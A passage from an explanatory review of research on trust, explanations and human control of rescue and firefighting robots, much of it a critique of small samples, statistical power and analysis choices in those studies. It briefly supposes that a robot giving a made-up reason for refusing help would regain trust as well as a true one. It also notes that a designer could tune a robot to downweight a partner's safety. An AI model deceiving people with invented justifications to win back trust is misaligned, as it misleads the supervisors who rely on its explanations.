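| **26 viewers (averages)** | | |
| Operator's workload (0–100) | 38.6 | 49.6 |
| Usability (0–100) | 64.6 | 47.0 |
| Trust in the robot's performance (0–7) | 5.82 | 5.54 |

The users liked TEAMS, although it took practice. Most found the joystick frustrating, and all felt that they had more control, and that control was easier, when the robot did the driving. The viewers, by contrast, rated TEAMS as more work and less usable, and thought that its operator would be less aware of the situation. Their trust in the two robots did not differ detectably (p = 0.43). Verhagen reports that the viewers preferred the joystick. On the scale as described, the published average of +1.31 would mean that they preferred TEAMS, but the sign is likely wrong, given their comments.

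The only firefighting expert who took part had experience driving such robots, and he too judged the systems from the videos. He agreed with the users and thought TEAMS would reduce the operator's workload. He preferred having a person identify the victims because computer vision struggles in smoke. But he also wanted operators to be able to take full manual control at times, since three proposals might not be enough.

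Verhagen concludes that videos judged by laypeople are a poor substitute for using the robot. The viewers' judgment had some basis, though, because people with the joystick typically found more than twice as many victims in the same time. For a fire brigade, that might well outweigh a few collisions. Four users are too few to settle the matter.

The comparison is also weak evidence about explanations, because TEAMS changed the driving, the choice of destination and the display together. Two of the four users hardly looked at the chart. One said that their trust grew because the robot "really went to the cell it said", which is a good reason to trust it but doesn't depend on the chart. More explanation might not have helped. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), 12 people were less satisfied with very frequent explanations than with moderately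 frequent ones. They also trusted the robot less, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The experiment also did not measure trust by behaviour. Operators had to choose one of the three proposals, so they could not show distrust by sending the robot somewhere else. If operators had the manual control that the expert wanted, researchers could count how often they rejected all three proposals and check whether those rejections were justified.

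### When nobody can check the answer

The expert also suggested that on some missions the robot might map the building before going to the victims. Whether it should do so is a moral question, unlike whether it can reach a victim without crashing, which is a question of fact. The rule that makes places near victims attractive already contains an answer to the moral question.

The scout's advice has a moral part too. Suppose that the gear costs a total of one minute and that a death costs the team ten minutes of repeated searching. Putting on the gear then pays off when

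p × 10 > 1

where p is the probability of danger, so the robot should advise it above 10%. The rules of the game fix the ten minutes. In a real town, the cost is somebody's life, and no sensor can measure how many minutes of delay it is worth. Wang and colleagues point out that a designer can lower the weight a robot gives to its partner's health. Such a robot could call a building safe when a more cautious one, with the same readings, would call it dangerous. Research on robots that take people's trust into account has usually assumed that human and robot want the same thing, according to *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024).

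To tell whether people's trust is calibrated, researchers need to measure how much trust the robot deserves. For factual advice, they can use accuracy. In another of the dissertation's experiments, 80 people performed a simulated rescue with a virtual agent that gave them three pieces of advice about approaching rain. The second was wrong, so the agent's cumulative accuracy was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. People's trust ratings rose and fell with its accuracy, most closely in teams where the person and the agent had to carry out every action together (a rank correlation of 0.69).

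Even here, trust that matched the agent's record did not keep people from following its wrong advice. The published rates imply that 18 of the 20 people in those teams followed it. They gave their rating only after seeing the result, and nothing in the advice itself showed that it was wrong.

Moral decisions have no comparable accuracy score. Verhagen acknowledges that "no absolute ground truth exists" for when a robot should hand a morally sensitive decision to a human. The firefighting experiment therefore had no standard against which to compare its ratings of moral trust. Researchers could use the brigade's guidelines, but these help least in the hard cases. They could also measure how often the robot does what its supervisor thinks is right. By that standard, two supervisors with different priorities should trust the same robot to different degrees, and a callous supervisor's trust in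 a callous robot would count as well calibrated.

Some moral decisions are still more than a matter of opinion. If a robot keeps cooling a storeroom while someone is dying next door, nearly everyone will agree that the robot's choice is wrong, and a supervisor who trusts it to set priorities trusts it too much. The difficult cases are those where informed people disagree, such as how much danger a firefighter should face for a victim who may not survive.

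People also learn less from experience in those cases. A driver who hears the robot hit a wall learns something about its navigation. But if the robot evacuates three people first and the fire then destroys the floor, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had fought the fire first.

The firefighting game in *When Robots Say No* shows that trust can recover without any such check. Halfway through, the robot refused to help the player with a fire because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Some players received only the message "I'm busy", while others learned the reason. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell from about 8 to below 5 in both groups, then rose by the end to 7.89 among those who knew the reason and 6.21 among the rest. The reason was true, but the players had no way of knowing that, so a robot that made it up would probably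 have regained just as much trust.

The scout experiment suggests a more limited use for explanations in moral decisions. These decisions depend on facts, and a robot can report how sure it is of them. In the burning office, it might be certain that there are three people but only 60% sure that the smoke is spreading fast. A supervisor could learn to step in when the robot is unsure of a fact that would change the decision, and researchers could check afterwards whether the robot was right about the smoke. But a confidence score doesn't help if the facts are certain and the robot still puts the victims before the firefighters' safety. The supervisor then has to know that this is the robot's priority and decide whether to accept it.

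## What small samples can and cannot show

Most of the experiments on robots' moral decisions involved between 5 and 72 people, and their most common result was that explanations made no detectable difference. How informative such a result is depends on the study's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. A study with 80% power to detect an effect will miss it one time in five. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) describes 80% as the usual default in research on people's behaviour.

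### How large a difference each study could detect

The student experiments each compared two groups of 20. Even if an explanation does nothing, the two groups' averages will differ somewhat, because people differ. The typical size of this chance difference is the standard error. Measured in standard deviations (the typical spread between people), it is

√(2/n) = √(2/20) ≈ 0.32

where n is the number of people in each group. To count as statistically significant, an observed difference usually has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to pass that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

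Detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.32 ≈ 0.9

With two groups of 20, an explanation would have to shift ratings by 0.9 standard deviations before a student had a good chance of noticing. Judging by the spread in Wu's data, that is roughly two thirds of a point on the trust scale from 0 to 7. The student would detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call medium, only about one time in three.

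The table gives the same calculation for the other studies, assuming ordinary tests on averages:

| Study | People | Comparison | Difference detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert discussion of control | 5 | No statistical test | – | – |
| Pandemic triage | 7 | No statistical test | – | – |
| Rescue priorities | 34 | Two groups of 17 | 0.99 | 29% |
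| Each student thesis | 40 | Two groups of 20 | 0.91 | 34% |
| Firefighting, explanations | 72 | One group of 24 against the other two | 0.79 | 40% |
| Firefighting, robots | 72 | Each person with both robots | 0.33 | 99% |
| Drone supervision | 274 | One group of about 69 against the other three | 0.46 | 86% |

The two firefighting rows describe the same experiment. Everyone worked with both robots, so stable differences between people cancelled out when the robots were compared. (The unit in the row for that comparison is the spread of the differences between each person's two ratings.) Each person saw only one type of explanation, however, so variation between people made it harder to detect an effect of explanations. Averaging each person's two ratings would have helped a little, but the comparison of explanations would still have been less sensitive than the comparison of robots. The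 predictions about the robots' autonomy were better supported than those about explanations, perhaps partly because the experiment was much better at testing them.

These samples are not small for the field. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of whether findings in human-robot interaction would hold up if repeated, draws on nine meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones. In the four that gave a median sample size, the median ranged from 21 to 37 people, while the effects were mostly small to moderate. Researchers also seldom check whether their samples are large enough to detect the effects they are looking for. Bartlett and colleagues found that five of 68 experimental papers from two conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported such a check, called a power analysis.

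### When everyone agrees

Five or seven people are too few for most statistical tests, but their answers can seem convincing when they all agree. For example, all seven health professionals were uncomfortable when the triage agent decided alone.

Suppose a share p of all health professionals would feel that way. The chance that seven picked at random all would is p⁷. If p were 65%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so seven unanimous answers support only the claim, at the usual 95% confidence, that at least 65% would agree. For the five experts on meaningful human control, the lower limit is 55%. Raising it to 95% would take 59 people who all agreed. These limits are optimistic, because the researchers did not pick either group at random.

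Small samples are much better at showing that something happens at all. If a problem affects a third of users, a sample of seven has a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The triage study needed only one participant who mistook the source of the agent's advice to show that people can make that mistake. A rarer problem could easily be missed. If it affects one user in 20, a sample of seven has only a 30% chance of including anyone affected.

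Bartlett and colleagues exempt descriptive and exploratory research from power analysis. They also accept underpowered experiments when suitable people are hard to find or when the experiment is a step towards larger studies, as long as the researchers report the low power and word their conclusions cautiously. Van der Waa and colleagues took roughly this approach when they presented their ratings as prompts for discussion.

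### What it takes to show that there is no effect

A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. Verhagen and colleagues correctly write that they found no evidence that explanations affect trust. They then suggest that, once a robot is basically transparent, additional explanations do not significantly increase trust. Their experiment would miss a medium effect more often than not, so it cannot support this second claim.

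Researchers could use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter. Before the study, they decide on the smallest difference that would matter to them, such as half a point on a five-point scale. They then test whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of at least that size. If so, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than half a point. They can run the test by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5 points.

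Zhang's experiment on delayed instructions shows how an equivalence test would work. Experienced control was almost the same with and without explanations, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from a fall of roughly 0.4 points to a rise of roughly 0.3. With limits of half a point, Zhang could have claimed that explanations changed experienced control by less than that. The test would fail with limits of a quarter of a point, which is roughly the rise that better predictions of the robot's behaviour should have produced. The researchers would have to choose the limits before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick limits that the data satisfy.

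With 20 people per group, the 90% interval extends about 0.53 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, so the students could not have ruled out a medium effect even if the two averages had been identical. Ruling one out with 80% power takes about 70 people per group if the true difference is zero.

Even the drone study has this problem in its advice about removing bad options, which Faas and colleagues based on finding no significant difference in responsibility between people with two, four and six options. They compared the four groups in pairs, and after correcting for the six tests this required, they would have detected a medium difference between two groups only about 60% of the time. The study therefore doesn't firmly establish that people with two, four and six options felt equally responsible, although the drop in responsibility among people with a single option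 is well established.

### Why significant results are often too large

In an experiment with two groups of 20, an observed difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If an explanation actually raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, about one experiment in seven would get a significant result, and the average rise in those experiments would be about 0.8. Anyone who read only the significant results would think the explanation more than twice as effective as it is. *Crisis Ahead?* uses the common name for this, the "winner's curse".

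The two most promising student results are about this size. Capacity trust was roughly 0.6 standard deviations higher with contrastive explanations and 0.7 higher with text. *Crisis Ahead?* cites a summary of a century of social psychology that found an average correlation of 0.21, equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. A repetition of either student experiment would probably find a smaller effect than the original, although explanations from robots may work better than the average intervention in social psychology.

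Correlations from small samples are just as uncertain. Zhang's correlation of 0.42 between predicting the robot and feeling in control came from 34 people, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.65. *Crisis Ahead?* cites a recommendation to use about 250 people for a stable estimate.

Low power also raises the proportion of significant results that are false. Imagine 100 ideas for better explanations, of which 20 have a medium effect and 80 have none. With 34% power, experiments would detect about seven of the 20. At the usual significance threshold, about four of the 80 would also appear to work. More than a third of the apparent successes would therefore be false, compared with a fifth at 80% power.

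### Many outcomes and a few chance findings

If an explanation affects nothing and researchers test five independent outcomes at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Four of the five students tested four outcomes each, and one of those 16 tests was significant. Chance alone would produce 0.8 significant results on average.

In the 72-person experiment, Verhagen and colleagues tested whether explanations affected five outcomes: capacity trust, moral trust, reported agreement, overrides and the control score. Only the effect on overrides was significant, and the published statistic implies a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03. The simplest correction for five tests, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, so the effect would no longer be significant.

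After the same correction, three of the four effects of the robots' autonomy would remain significant, those on moral trust and on both measures of agreement. The cautious robot's advantage in the control score, with a p-value just under 0.03, would not. The statistically weakest findings therefore include the experiment's two most quotable ones, that consequence explanations lead people to intervene and that less autonomy gives people more control.

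This correction may be too severe. The five outcomes are related, so testing them is less likely to produce a false positive than running five independent tests. The researchers had also predicted that consequences would reduce agreement with the more autonomous robot, and a predicted result deserves more credit than a pattern noticed afterwards. But this was one of eight predictions, and the effect on overrides was not specific to the more autonomous robot.

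### About 1,900 decisions by 72 people

One test in the 72-person study has a different problem. Verhagen and colleagues used a chi-square test to compare how people responded to each of the robot's allocations: by leaving it alone, taking the decision themselves or handing it to the robot. The test gave χ² = 27.90 (p < 0.0001), with an effect size, Cramér's V, of 0.086. For three explanations and three responses, these are related by

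V = √(χ² / 2N)

where N is the number of decisions. Solving for N gives 27.90 / (2 × 0.086²), or about 1,900. That is about 26 decisions per person over the two tasks.

The chi-square test assumes that the decisions are independent, as if 1,900 people had each made one. But someone who likes to stay in charge will override the robot repeatedly, while someone who trusts it may never do so. If a few people who like to stay in charge happened to be in the group that saw consequences, their repeated overrides would look like an effect of the explanation.

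A standard rough correction divides χ² by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5, and χ² would fall to about 8.0. The threshold for significance in this test is 9.49. A ρ of only about 0.08 would be enough to make the result non-significant.

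The paper does not report ρ, but people varied widely in how often they took back decisions that the more autonomous robot should have handed over. Some of that variation is due to chance, because each person faced only a few such decisions.

The main finding about overrides comes from a rank-based analysis of variance, not from this test. That analysis uses one agreement rate for each person with each robot and accounts for each person appearing twice. The follow-up comparisons between explanations used the same rates. The main results on trust, reported agreement and control all come from analyses of this kind.

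The chi-square test is the only statistical support for the more detailed claim that people who saw consequences in particular took more decisions themselves. That test and its follow-ups wrongly treat each decision as independent. The researchers corrected the follow-ups for the number of comparisons, but this does not make the decisions independent. The chart suggesting that consequences mattered most at high moral sensitivity also counts individual decisions, and the researchers report no test of that pattern.

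A multilevel model would handle all this in one analysis. For decisions that the robot kept, a simple version would be

log-odds of taking over = a + b·C + c·S + d·(C × S) + uᵢ

C is one if the person saw consequences and zero otherwise, S is the moral sensitivity score, and uᵢ is person i's tendency to take over. b captures whether seeing consequences leads to more interventions, and d captures whether that effect grows with sensitivity. Further terms could separate the two robots, the other explanations and the four kinds of decision, so that a reaction to sending firefighters into the heat would not be mistaken for a reaction to the score. Because the model includes each person's tendency, it does not treat 26 decisions by one person as evidence from 26 people. The model would make better use of the data, but there would still be only 24 people per explanation.

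### Who takes part

Testing more students would make the results more precise, but only for students. The rescue and firefighting experiments relied mostly on people from the researchers' university and on acquaintances. Firefighters helped design several of the studies, but none of the firefighting experiments tested a group of firefighters as supervisors. *Crisis Ahead?* lists reliance on students, and on educated people in rich Western countries, among the reasons findings may not apply to other people.

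It is hard to predict how firefighters would differ from the students in the experiment. They already know that a roof can collapse, so they might learn little from a list of consequences. They might take over from the robot more often because they are confident they can do better, or less often because the situation frightens them less. Consequence explanations could therefore affect professionals more or less than they affected the students, and testing more students would not show which.

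In the dissertation, Verhagen explains that the studies used laypeople because it is difficult to recruit and train enough experts. Verhagen also argues that simplified tasks suit general questions about explanations, and that interacting with a simulated robot in real time is more realistic than reading a description or watching a recording.

The paper on the 72-person experiment defends its sample more forcefully. Its authors say that holding every session face to face made a larger and more diverse group infeasible but kept participants deeply engaged, which online studies often fail to do. They also say that the gender balance was good, that participants varied in psychological traits relevant to the task, and that high stakes and time pressure occur well beyond firefighting. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people.

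The argument about engagement is reasonable, since a supervisor who is half watching television would tell researchers little about control. The other arguments are weaker. The middle half of participants spanned only one point on the nine-point scale for risk-taking, which is not much variety. Most researchers test nobody, so this experiment is better than most, but that doesn't show that 72 people are enough. The paper does not report a power analysis.

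Faas and colleagues ran their study online, recruiting 280 people aged 18 to 71 through Prolific. The monitoring and decisions took less than eight minutes in total, compared with up to half an hour in the firefighting experiment. The researchers asked for reasons after every decision, and the answers showed that people stayed engaged and did not pick actions at random. This weakens the case that supervision studies need to be face to face, at least for short tasks. But such a short study cannot show how people behave once they know a robot well, or after an hour in which nothing has gone wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that nothing real was at stake and that most participants probably had little experience with drones.

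### Getting more out of each participant

Faas and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 271 people to detect a medium effect across their four groups with 95% power. They recruited 280, excluded six under rules they had registered in advance, and published the data. The 72-person experiment was also registered in advance, but it was still likely to miss a medium effect of explanations, since registration alone does not make a study more sensitive.

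To run a power analysis, researchers also have to decide how large an effect would matter in practice. Suppose a fire brigade would adopt consequence explanations if they raised the share of necessary interventions from the 27% in the 72-person experiment to 40%. If the standard deviation between people were 30 percentage points, as in that experiment, the increase would be 0.43 standard deviations. Detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 85 people per group, or 170 hour-long sessions for a single comparison.

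Showing each person both types of explanation would require fewer participants. If people's results with the two explanations correlate at 0.5, 34 people are enough to detect a medium difference, compared with 128 split between two groups. But people who have read that iron may fall and block the exit will remember it when the robot next shows them only a chart. Varying the order would reveal some of this carry-over but not remove it.

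Researchers can also combine their efforts. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues report in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) that most simulations in this field have been used in only one or two studies. They propose shared simulations with interchangeable parts, and standard templates for describing studies. Their own firefighting simulation is available online, and other researchers can change the type of explanation and the robot's autonomy.

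The student theses used a common simulation and apparently shared a baseline group. Sharing a baseline is efficient if the researchers plan for it. When five groups are each compared with the same baseline, it should be about √5, or 2.2, times as large as each of them. A baseline of 45 people would have lowered the detectable difference from about 0.9 standard deviations to below 0.8 in all five experiments.

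Pooling the results of several experiments would help more. Four experiments that each tested the same explanation on two groups of 20 would together have enough people to detect a difference of about 0.45. Pooling five experiments on five different explanations would not show whether any one of them works. Pooling also requires researchers to publish averages and spreads for every outcome, including the disappointing ones, but two of the five theses gave only p-values or reported that nothing was significant. *Crisis Ahead?* found the same obstacle in most of the meta-analyses it reviewed, some of which had to leave studies out. In *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues propose a standard format for these details, which researchers would put in an appendix to save space in the paper. Such a format could also have settled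 whether the ratings of the robot's responsibility were reversed in the control score.

Video studies are the easiest way to reach more people, but people may react differently to watching a robot than to using it. People who watched recordings of the TEAMS navigation system disagreed with those who had used it. Verhagen notes that earlier comparisons of videos with live encounters, mostly involving social robots, usually found that people reacted similarly to both or more favourably in person. Joystick driving was an exception, making a better impression on video. Another 200 viewers would have made the ratings more precise, but would not have shown what it is like to steer through smoke. Verhagen suspects that professionals who have operated such robots could judge a video better, and would like to recruit enough of them to test this.

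An interactive browser simulation may be a better compromise, because participants would still have to decide whether to override the robot during the countdown. Researchers could run one comparison both online and in person, and use the online version for larger samples only if the results agreed.
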